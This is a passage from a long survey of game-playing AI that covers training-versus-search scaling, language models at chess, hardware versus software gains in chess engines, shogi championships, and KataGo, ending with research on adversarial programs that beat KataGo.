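Ten times the training cuts the search needed by a factor of about 15, so multiplying training by k cuts it by a factor of about k^1.18. Doubling the training, for example, cuts it by a factor of about 2.3.

Suppose a player takes 10^15 operations to train and 3 billion operations to choose each move. By Jones's estimate, a player trained with 10^16 operations would be as strong with 200 million per move. The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and saves 2.8 billion per move, so it reduces total computation only if the player makes more than about 3.2 million moves. Jones had expected search to take much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. He explains the result by noting that search has to find a good move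 in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

Even in Hex, the trade between training and search ends once the player examines only one position per move, and neither can improve on perfect play. In chess the rate of exchange probably changes with the amount of search. Braun's engine gained 469 Elo when its search grew from 100 lines to 1,000, but only 137 when it grew from 10,000 to 100,000. When the search is already large, a modest improvement in the network could therefore replace a lot of it, if further training still produced such an improvement.

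Later work supports Jones's broader finding that strength rises predictably with training computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. Their *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also suggests that AlphaZero's network was too small for the computation used to train it, though they warn that their scaling curve may not apply to larger games. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a new formula to Jones's search measurements, so it isn't an independent replication. None of these papers shows how much search extra training can replace in chess.

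### Language models that play chess

General-purpose language models play far worse than networks trained for chess. In *ChessBench* (July 2026), Anthropic's Claude summarizes benchmark results. The highest rating is 1149, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by 1119 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These ratings are typical of casual players. Newer models have come out since.

Illegal moves are still common. The benchmark multiplies the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. The upper limit is 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 24% for Claude Fable 5. Models were much less reliable two years earlier. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o gave illegal moves in 12.7% of 1,000 puzzles and Claude 3 Opus in 46.4%. A model that made illegal moves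 12.7% of the time would have almost no chance of completing a 40-move game legally.

Another benchmark, LLM Chess, first pitted models against an opponent that moved at random, which early models couldn't beat. According to Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player by September 2025. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering did clearly better than others, though many leading models still struggled to finish games. Ratings from different pools aren't comparable, according to LLM Chess's *Leaderboard*, so this 1149 can't be compared with the 2374 of Lc0's transformer.

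Reasoning in words could serve as a kind of search, but teaching a model to search this way directly has not worked well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes training a 7-billion-weight model on alpha-beta searches written in English. This made the model play worse, while training it only to name the best move made it play better.

General language models' weakness at chess seems to come more from their training than from the transformer design. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports that a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, close to the 2682 that DeepMind's network reached on the same test. The training data of general models includes plenty of text about chess, but developers rarely emphasise the game in training.

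All these ratings are for models that choose their own moves. A language model that can call Stockfish may play as well as Stockfish, but its rating is then almost no evidence of its own chess skill. Writing an engine, as Claude did for Hogarth's Sable, tests programming skill.

Queen, a 4-billion-weight model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, falls in between. It contains an Lc0 network that reads the board and a language model that turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for the Lc0 network by itself. Without that network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Nearly all of Queen's strength therefore comes from Lc0, and letting the language model choose the move lowers the rating by 290 points.

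### How much search has learning replaced in chess?

In the DeepMind team's tournament, AlphaZero's network rated 1620 with one run per move and 2502 with a search of 400 simulated lines, a gain of 882 points. Lc0's 2024 transformer rates 2374 without search on roughly the same scale. Better training and design have therefore added about 85% as many points as the search added to AlphaZero. The transformer needs about 8 billion operations per move, while AlphaZero's search needed about 700 billion.

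But 400 lines is a very small search. It would take less than a hundredth of a second at the speed AlphaZero reached in its matches. Both Lc0 and Stockfish still search for as long as the clock allows.

The networks' skill also comes from search during training. The data for the largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* came from 500 million self-play games of about 200 positions each, with around 600 simulated lines per move. Generating it took up to 60 trillion network evaluations. That much computation makes sense when volunteers share it and the network later plays millions of games, or when a program has to move instantly. An engine with two hours on its clock does far better if it also searches during the game.

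## How much of chess progress came from better programs, and how much from faster computers?

Between the mid-1990s and 2020, the best chess programs for desktop computers gained more than 1,000 Elo, partly from faster processors and partly from better programming. How much each contributed matters for Sutton's argument, which credits growing computation with most long-run progress. In the most direct experiment so far, better programs account for 37% to 63% of the gain, depending on how one counts. Some of the improvement in programs also came from computation, which developers used to train networks and test changes.

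### Christiano's question

In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment on this question. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he distinguished three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Software of the third kind, such as a rule that helps only in a deep search or a huge table of stored results, makes an engine stronger on a new machine but may be useless on an old one.

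Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware of its own time, and the new engine gets just enough computation to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets just enough computation to win. Suppose the new engine needs only 1% of the old engine's computation in the first match, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's in the second. Programs would then have become 100 times more efficient on the old hardware, and the remaining factor of 100 in the second match would come from the new engine's adaptation to bigger machines.

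He wanted the answer to predict how fast AI would improve if research on it grew enormously, so he asked experimenters to leave out any knowledge that had taken a large computer to produce, such as endgame tables and learned heuristics, or at least to measure its effect.

### New engines on old hardware

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor Hippke imitated slower processors by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, which has a hand-written evaluation, could search. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's rating if run on a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke kept the engine's memory constant, though, which may be unrealistic for a machine that old.

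After Christiano's post, Hippke repeated the test in a form that others could reproduce. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, started with Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move, where the CCRL list rates it 3302. It then played a copy of itself with half as many positions, that copy played one with half as many again, and so on for twelve halvings. This table gives every fourth result, so each row has a sixteenth of the computation of the row above:

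| Positions per move | Rating | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold cut in computation lowers Elo nine times as much at the bottom of the table as at the top. Doubling computation therefore doesn't always add the same number of Elo points, and any estimate that assumes it does will be wrong for part of the range.

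Using speeds measured on old processors, Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997. Real engines on home computers reached that level around 2006, so better programs were worth about ten years of hardware progress. The speeds assigned to each year could be off by a factor of a few. Hippke also ran the engine unchanged, although a programmer could have adapted it to an old processor.

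Stockfish 8 has no neural network, so network training played no part in this result. Hippke's 2020 test also included Lc0, which needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 and did worse on slow processors. Hippke suggested training a network on a modern machine and running it on a very old one, which is roughly what Nicholas Carlini did six years later.

### Old engines on new hardware

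In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation narrowed the gap by 189 Elo, but it needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

The share of progress that came from faster hardware depends on how the progress is measured. CCRL puts the two versions 379 points apart, so faster hardware would explain half the progress. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where new versions play old ones, the gap is 631 points and hardware explains only 30%. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less per side, and assumed the result would hold in longer ones.

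The comparison with Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s, covers a much longer period. On the same modern processor, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games to Stockfish 13 and drew the other 18, all with White. Hippke calculated a gap of 941 Elo, which puts Rebel at 2689 on modern hardware. A Swedish rating list had put it at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Faster hardware therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern processor.

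That percentage is uncertain because the 2415 and Stockfish's 3630 come from different rating lists, and an error of 100 points in matching them would change the hardware gain by more than a third. Hippke also didn't regard the percentage as a constant. Extra computation adds less and less playing strength, so the share due to hardware falls as the period gets longer, from about half over ten years to less than a quarter over 25.

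The result looks different when measured by computation. Stockfish 13 needed to search only about 20,000 positions per move to play as well as Rebel did with 16 million, a factor of 800. Rebel would need a far larger factor to match Stockfish 13 at full speed, if it could do so at all. A test of Fruit 2.1, a later engine from 2005, suggests how hard that would be. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network, and Stockfish still crushed it (summarised in *The future of computer chess*, syzygy, 2025).

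### Estimates from the historical record

Earlier estimates attributed more of the progress to hardware. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes a 2010 test by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. On the same hardware, the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 Elo stronger than the 1995 version. Computers had become about 1,000 times faster over that period, or ten doublings, and Hyatt's experiments suggested that each doubling added roughly 80 Elo. Hardware therefore contributed 800 points, and software about a third of the total progress. Hyatt doubted that the total was as large as 1,160 but trusted the ratio. The ratio is also open to doubt, because Hippke's table suggests that the later doublings were probably worth much less than the early ones.

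Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute even more of the progress to hardware. They collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo. At that rate, the 38% annual growth in computing power corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year.

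But programs were improving over the same 62 years. A regression on computing power therefore attributes to hardware any gains from better programming that came at the same pace, and only the rest to software. The resulting split is consistent with Hippke's results only if most of the programming improvements needed more powerful machines to be useful, and Stockfish 8's performance at 1997 speeds suggests otherwise.

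Surveys of the older evidence gave intermediate estimates. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. AI Impacts, a project that collects data relevant to AI forecasts, judged the estimates for chess very noisy but consistent with an even split.

### Carlini's experiment

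In November 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, ran modern engines on a real computer from the Deep Blue era (*Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini 2026). The second-hand desktop had a 200 MHz Pentium Pro and 64 megabytes of memory, and would have cost $4,000 to $5,000 new. He also used a modern machine with a Ryzen 7 processor. Language models wrote the code, including a tiny operating system that starts from a floppy disk and does little except connect the engine to the internet.

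Carlini worked with two engines, the 1996 version of Crafty and Stockfish. He gradually updated Crafty with techniques that programmers have learned since, including late-move reductions, correction history and a small NNUE-type neural network. *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi* (Notarianni, 2026) gives the Stockfish version as 17. Carlini first changed Stockfish only enough to run on the Pentium Pro, making it use 32-bit arithmetic and fit in memory. He then altered its algorithms and tuned it for that processor.

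| Engine | Machine | 1 second per move | 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
| Crafty, 1996 | Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | |
| Crafty, modernised | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, unadapted port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 |
| Stockfish, tuned port | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

At one second per move, the modernised Crafty on the Pentium Pro was about 100 Elo stronger than the 1996 Crafty on the Ryzen, and the tuned Stockfish was about 230 Elo stronger. In a 100-game match, a modern engine on the Pentium Pro won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on the Ryzen. That is a score of 86.5%, or a lead of 323 Elo. The one-second ratings of the tuned Stockfish and the 1996 Crafty predict a score of 79%, which is consistent with the match given the margins of error.

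With 30 seconds per move, the tuned Stockfish reached 3180 ± 80. Carlini estimates 3300 for games at the slow pace of a world championship, partly by assuming that every tripling of the time adds about 70 points. That matches the 71-point gain from 10 to 30 seconds, but the gain from 1 to 10 seconds was about 125 points per tripling. Since the gains were already shrinking, 3300 may be slightly too high.

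Even 3180 would be far above Kasparov's rating of just under 2800. Nobody has played the match, as Notarianni points out, and ratings from games between engines don't translate exactly into ratings against people. But the engine's rating would have to be several hundred points too high for Kasparov to be the favourite.

The experiment also settles a doubt from 2021, because the modernised Crafty ran a neural network in 64 megabytes of memory. A commenter on Christiano's post had thought a network would need more memory than a 1997 machine had, and so had recommended testing a version of Stockfish without one.

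### The order of the two improvements

Carlini attributes 720 of the total gain of 1,335 Elo, or 54%, to better programming. The other 615 points are exactly what the 1996 Crafty gained at one second per move when it moved from the Pentium Pro to the Ryzen, going from a rating of 1999 to 2614. The split therefore seems to use one-second ratings throughout, counting the hardware upgrade first and the program upgrade second. On that basis, a modern engine on the Ryzen must be rated 1999 + 1,335 = 3334.

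The split between software and hardware changes if the program is upgraded first. On the Pentium Pro, the tuned Stockfish is 847 points stronger than the 1996 Crafty (2846 − 1999), while the unadapted port is only 497 points stronger (2496 − 1999). These differences are calculated from Carlini's ratings and are not his own estimates of software's contribution.

| How to count | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Software's share |
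|---|---|---|---|
| New machine first | 720 | 615 | 54% |
| Tuned program first | 847 | 488 | 63% |
| Unadapted program first | 497 | 838 | 37% |

The three rows have the same total because they start and finish at the same ratings. They divide it differently because the value of a better program depends on the machine. If R is the rating, the two ways of measuring the software gain differ by

R(new program, new machine) − R(old program, new machine) − R(new program, old machine) + R(old program, old machine).

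The tuned port gives 3334 − 2614 − 2846 + 1999 = −127, and the unadapted port gives +223. A negative number means the two improvements partly replace each other, as one would expect from diminishing returns, while a positive number means the new program reaches its full strength only on the new machine.

The unadapted port suffers from the problem Christiano described. Stockfish's developers write for current processors, and they list better use of modern processor instructions among the main improvements in version 18. The Pentium Pro has none of the vector instructions that make an NNUE network fast. Tuning for the old machine recovered 350 points, far more than the margins of error.

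Christiano wanted the modern engine that works best on a small computer, even if another engine works better on a large one. By that standard the tuned port is the right choice, and today's knowledge of chess programming would have added about 850 points on a Pentium Pro. The unadapted port measures only how much of Stockfish's strength survives when someone moves the existing code to an old machine.

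One neutral way to divide the total is to average the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. Software gets 784 points, or 59%, with the tuned port and 609, or 46%, with the unadapted one, so even whether software or hardware contributed more depends on the port.

The software gain also depends on thinking time. At ten seconds per move, the gain on the Pentium Pro is 726 points with the tuned port and 557 with the unadapted one. Tuning therefore adds 169 points, compared with 350 at one second per move, probably because the longer thinking time makes up for some of the old machine's slowness.

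Carlini's total may be wrong. The modernised Crafty gained 719 points on the Pentium Pro, and 719 + 615 is 1,334, almost exactly his figure. He may have added two separate gains instead of measuring a modern engine on the Ryzen. An end point of 3334 is also well below the 3700 or so that he quotes for modern Stockfish, although that rating probably comes from other conditions. If the end point is wrong, so are the percentages and the hardware gains for the modern engines, but the software gains of 847 and 497 on the Pentium Pro wouldn't change.

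### The computation behind the better programs

In all these tests, a program counts as software however much computation went into making it. Carlini's engines ran on a 1996 machine, but nobody could have produced them on one. Other people had used their computers to train the networks and test the search rules.

Testing one small change to Stockfish can take months of processor time. A change from December 2025, worth one or two Elo, made the engine reduce its search depth slightly more at positions where it expects every move to fail. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025), the change passed after 141,120 games with short thinking times and 66,576 with longer ones. At Fishtest's average of about a minute of processor time per game, those games would take about 144 days on one processor core. In Hippke's benchmarks for Stockfish 8, a 16-core processor from 2021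 was about 11,500 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, or roughly 720 times as fast per core. The Pentium would have needed almost 300 years to play the same games.

The computation needed for training is harder to estimate. Suppose that, to produce training data for a small network, a large one scores 100 billion positions once each, at a billion multiplications per position. Lc0's current networks need more than that per position, and the estimate leaves out the games that produced the positions. Even so, the total is 10^20 multiplications. That would take about 16,000 years on a Pentium Pro doing one per clock cycle, and about three years at a trillion per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 1997.

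In 2021, a commenter on Christiano's post objected that the ideas behind modern engines were mostly old, and that engines had improved because new hardware made it practical to train neural networks. Christiano replied that he mainly wanted to know how performance responds to more research, including research on networks, and that evidence from other kinds of software would still be informative. Another commenter pointed him to a similar test of programs that solve logic problems.

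The objection is strong against Carlini's 847 points but weaker against Hippke's results with Stockfish 8. That version's evaluation was hand-written, and the program would still have been about ten years ahead of its time on a 1997 computer. But Fishtest had helped select its search rules, so the objection still partly applies.

The ideas also need far less computation than the final details. A programmer in 1996 who had read a description of late-move reductions could have added them to an engine that afternoon and learned within a few hundred games that they helped a great deal. Detecting a change worth one Elo takes hundreds of thousands of games. Training a simple network doesn't require the billions of positions used for Lc0 either, as Hogarth's Sable shows, although Sable was trained on a home computer vastly faster than a Pentium Pro.

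A fair account would therefore treat computation during development as a third input, alongside people's ideas and the machine that plays the game. This computation includes the training runs, the games and searches that produced the training data, and all the test games, including those for changes that failed. One way to measure its effect would be to build a modern engine using no more computation than a well-funded team had in 1996. The programmer could use every published idea, but would have to train the network and set the numbers in the search rules within that limit. The difference in strength between that engine and Carlini's tuned port would show how much of the 847 points depended on later computers. A simpler test would replace the network in the modernised Crafty with the engine's old evaluation and measure how much strength it loses on the Pentium Pro.

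Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, come close to estimating this hidden input. They measured how much less computation Stockfish needed over time to reach the same level of play, and compared that with the number of tests run on Fishtest each day. Their model, which economists use for the growth of productivity, is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ,

where A is the engine's efficiency, I is the research input, and θ, β and λ are constants. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find as the engine gets better, and a larger λ means that extra research helps more. If research grows at a steady rate for long enough, efficiency rises in proportion to I^(λ/β). With λ/β at 0.5, for example, four times as much testing would eventually double the engine's efficiency.

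Erdil and colleagues warn that an analysis that counts only researchers can miss growth in the computing power used for experiments. Using the number of Fishtest tests as the research input captures some of this computing power. But each test combines a person's idea with the computer time needed to check it, so the number of tests can't separate the two. The count also leaves out the training of the networks, which caused the one conspicuous jump in Stockfish's efficiency, in 2020.

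## What happened in shogi and Go?

Results in shogi and Go help show whether Stockfish's design wins because of something particular to chess. In shogi, hybrid engines and AlphaZero-style engines have both won the main championship since 2019, and neither type has taken a clear lead. In Go, deep networks with Monte Carlo tree search have had no serious rival since 2016.

### How captured pieces change the search

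A shogi player can use a turn to place a captured piece on almost any empty square as their own, which is called a drop. Drops give a typical shogi position about 80 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. To look ten turns ahead, an alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering has to score about 105 million positions in chess and 6.6 billion in shogi. At 100 million positions a second, that takes about one second in chess and just over a minute in shogi. Real engines prune much more than this, but they have far more moves to prune in shogi.

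Captures in shogi are also less likely to lead to a quiet position. When chess players exchange rooks, both rooks leave the game, and an engine that plays out the remaining captures usually reaches a quiet position within a few turns. After the same exchange in shogi, each player has a rook to drop, perhaps with check, so the fighting can start again at once. Because captured pieces stay in the game, the number of pieces never falls, which rules out anything like the endgame tablebases of chess.

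Nasu designed NNUE for shogi, so its inputs cover captured pieces as well as those on the board. Shiba and Noda's slides on the state of shogi AI, *将棋AIの進化と最前線*, give the total as 81 × 1,548 = 125,388, about three times as many as in the first chess version.

### AlphaZero against Elmo

AlphaZero's first shogi opponent was Elmo, the 2017 world champion program. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, a score of 91%. This corresponds to a lead of 402 Elo, four times its lead over Stockfish 8 in the same paper. Part of the difference arises because draws, which keep rating gaps small, are much rarer in shogi than in chess. AlphaZero overtook Elmo after less than two hours of training. In the match it examined about 40,000 positions a second, while Elmo examined 35 million.

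Elmo played under the same conditions that Romstad criticised in the chess match. Those conditions may have exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but they are unlikely to explain 90 wins out of 100. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Elmo or Stockfish did, which led them to doubt the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess and shogi.

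Elmo's evaluation was already learned, but it was a sum of weights, the kind of evaluation Nasu set out to replace. The match is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaZero would have done against an alpha-beta engine with a neural network. Shogi programmers had such engines from 2018.

### Championship results

The World Computer Shogi Championship takes place every May. Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*, lists these winners:

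| Year | Winner | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hefeweizen | Alpha-beta |
| 2019 | YaneuraOu | Alpha-beta with NNUE |
| 2020 (online replacement) | Suisho | Alpha-beta with NNUE |
| 2021 | elmo | Alpha-beta |
| 2022 | dlshogi | Deep network with tree search |
| 2023 | dlshogi | Deep network with tree search |
| 2024 | Hey, you wanna be a CSA member? | Alpha-beta with NNUE |

Tadao Yamaoka's dlshogi runs on graphics cards and follows AlphaZero's design. In November 2021 Takizawa (2021) noted that it had not yet won a prize at the championship, although it had helped spread deep learning among shogi programmers. Dlshogi won the title six months later and again the following year.

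In 2024 dlshogi almost won a third time. It came ninth in the second preliminary round, one place too low for the final, and got in only because another team could not attend. It then beat the eventual champion and finished level with it on 5.5 points out of 7. The tie-break adds up the scores of the opponents that each program defeated, and dlshogi lost it by 15 to 16.5. It would have won the title if it had won its last game instead of drawing. The champion was an entry by Noda, the programmer who had put Nasu's network into Stockfish.

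The 2026 championship also went to a tie-break. A newcomer called Hisui finished level with Ryfamate and took the title, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. Third place went to dlshogi, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026), where Hisui's name is given as "Hyocho".

Results this close depend heavily on luck, particularly on who moves first. In the 2026 final, the side that moved first scored 83.9%, counting draws as half. In the five finals up to 2024, leaving out the online event, the first mover scored 57%. Each finalist plays seven games, so it moves first in three or four of them. At the 2026 rate, a program as strong as its opponents would average 3.84 points over the seven games if it moved first in four, and 3.16 if it moved first in three. That difference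 is larger than the margin in either of these finals.

Besides the engine's design, the championship also tests a team's hardware, which the organisers don't restrict, and its opening book, a stored list of good early moves. Shiba and Noda explain that programmers now build and correct these books automatically through self-play. A good book saves thinking time, steers the game towards favourable positions and makes up for errors in the evaluation. Another tournament, the Denryu-sen, has run online since 2020 and added an event with identical hardware in 2022. That removes the advantage of more expensive hardware, although no single machine suits both designs equally well.

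According to Shiba and Noda, alpha-beta engines are reputed to be stronger in the endgame and deep networks in the opening. This is plausible because shogi endgames are races to checkmate, which reward exact calculation, while few openings can be calculated to a clear result.

The two designs have also begun to merge. Programmers used to train NNUE networks on scores from alpha-beta engines playing against themselves. Now they replace those scores with a deep network's estimates, much as Stockfish's developers do with Lc0. When an NNUE engine wins a title, part of its strength may therefore come from a deep network.

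Neither design has a lasting edge in this record. Alpha-beta engines won five of the seven titles up to 2024, but dlshogi won two of the last three and tied for first in the other. In chess, by contrast, Stockfish won every TCEC season from late 2020 to April 2026. Shogi's larger choice of moves may favour a network that can pick out the few worth searching. Part of the difference may also come from Stockfish's enormous testing effort rather than from the games themselves.

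### Why Go needed deep networks

Go players take turns placing identical stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

A chess engine gets a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces, but counting stones in Go is almost useless for judging who is ahead. A group of twenty stones might be safe, or it might already have no way to escape capture, in which case it counts for the opponent. Whether the group is safe can depend on a fight that lasts dozens of turns or on a single stone on the other side of the board.

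Ladders are the simplest example. One player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to gain a liberty, and the first player threatens it again from the other side. The chase zigzags diagonally to the edge, where the fleeing group is captured, unless a friendly stone lies in its path. Human beginners learn to follow a ladder across the board by eye, since every move is forced. A search that stops after ten turns may end well short of the stone that decides the outcome. Chess engines can play out captures until a position is quiet, but Go has no way to settle a position with so little computation.

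Programmers got around the problem in 2006 with the first version of Monte Carlo tree search. It played random moves to the end of the game, where the score is easy to count, and averaged the results over many such games. Plaat recalls that this worked much better in Go than the exhaustive methods game researchers were used to. Progress then stalled for years around strong amateur level. In March 2016, AlphaGo, which added deep networks to the search, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1. Experts had thought that grandmaster-level play was still at least a decade away.

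Go's rules also suit convolutional networks unusually well. Silver and colleagues point out that a pattern means the same wherever it occurs on the board, that liberties depend on neighbouring points, and that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Chess and shogi suit these networks less well because pawns move in only one direction and some pieces can move across the whole board.

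No strong Go engine seems to combine alpha-beta with a small, fast network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) says that the leading open-source programs, KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, all follow AlphaZero's approach, and that the closed programs Golaxy and FineArt probably do too. The lack of a strong hybrid is only weak evidence that one couldn't work, because few people may have tried to build one.

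However, alpha-beta search is likely to be difficult in Go, which has about 250 legal moves per turn. Even with perfect move ordering, looking ten turns ahead requires scoring roughly 2 trillion positions, which takes more than five hours at 100 million a second.

Updating the network after each move would be easy, as most moves only add one stone. The harder problem is judging a group, which requires tracing which stones are connected and where their liberties are, often across half the board. A deep network can do this in stages, but NNUE has only a few narrow layers after its first. Programmers could calculate liberties exactly and supply them as inputs, much as Stockfish's developers did with attacks between pieces. But one stone can change the liberties of several large groups at once, so the program would have to update many inputs.

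### What made KataGo efficient

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, follows AlphaZero's design but adds some Go knowledge. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes these additions and several general improvements to AlphaZero's training method. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. That took about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo, or about a fiftieth of the computation.

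Four of the improvements could apply to almost any game:

- **Varied search lengths.** AlphaZero's network learns the value of positions from one result per game, so it benefits from many games, while its move probabilities benefit from long searches. KataGo initially ran 600 simulated lines on a random quarter of moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the long searches. This averages 225 lines per move, so it produces about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 throughout.
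- **Forced exploration.** The search gives randomly favoured moves a minimum number of visits, then removes the unproductive ones before the network learns from them. The network therefore doesn't learn to copy experiments that failed.
- **Global pooling.** Some layers summarise the whole board and pass the summary back to each point. Lc0's squeeze-and-excitation layers do something similar.
- **Predicting the reply.** The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, which gives it more to learn from each position.

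Wu made two sets of Go-specific changes. In the first, the network predicts who will own each point at the end and by how much the game will be won. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, training on these predictions identifies the corner to correct, whereas training on the result alone doesn't. The second set adds inputs that the program calculates from the rules. They mark groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder would capture, and areas that are safe even if their owner passes forever. Wu tested this second set together with two small rules that shorten the end of the game.

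Wu measured each change by repeating about two days of training without it. The complete program reached 1,329 on the paper's own Elo scale. The saving in this table, calculated from Wu's figures, is the share of training computation that each change makes unnecessary.

| Change removed | Kind | Elo lost | Training needed to catch up | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied search lengths | General | 87 | 1.37× | 27% |
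| Forced exploration | General | 53 | 1.25× | 20% |
| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60× | 38% |
| Predicting the reply | General | 74 | 1.30× | 23% |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65× | 39% |
| Go inputs and ending rules | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55× | 35% |

Multiplying the factors gives about 3.6 for the general changes, 2.6 for the Go-specific ones and 9.1 for all six. This assumes the changes don't overlap. Wu suspects 9.1 is too low, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining advantage over ELF to differences in implementation.

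The division between general and Go-specific is also debatable. Ownership of points exists only in certain games, but Wu draws from it the general principle that if a result is made up of smaller results, training a network to predict those as well should help. On that view, only the last row is Go knowledge, and its factor of 1.55 is a modest part of the total. If the price of computation halved every two years, waiting about 15 months would save as much money. However, the Go inputs still helped at the end of the two-day run, and the experiment is too short to tell whether their advantage eventually disappears.

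Some of the general changes have proved useful in chess. Braun's small chess engine pools information across the board and predicts the next move's search results. But Braun warns that the best way to divide computation between playing many games and running long searches may differ from one type of game to another, and decided against using small-board Go to tune the engine.

KataGo has grown a great deal since 2019. By 2022 its strongest network had used more than 15,000 days of graphics-card time, compared with 513 for the original run. A version from May 2023 had 60 blocks of layers, each 320 channels wide, while the largest original network had 20 blocks of 256 channels. By Wu's rough measure (blocks times width squared), the 2023 version needed nearly five times as much computation per position.

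### Weak programs that beat KataGo

All this training left a serious flaw in KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though human amateurs can easily beat those programs. Their training method differed from AlphaZero's mainly in that the programs played only against fixed copies of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies, so they learned to exploit KataGo but hardly learned to play Go.

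The first attacker exploited the way Go games end, which is when both players pass. Under the strict computer rules KataGo used, the attacker's scattered stones could cancel territory that human players would award to KataGo. When KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

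Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory it can't lose. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker. In games without search, the modified version won 456 of 1,000 against the unmodified one, a loss of about 30 Elo.

The team then trained a new attacker against the modified KataGo and found a deeper problem. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring, too late to save the game.

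This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulated lines per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. The player even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. The same approach works against other strong Go programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

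### Attempts to repair the fault

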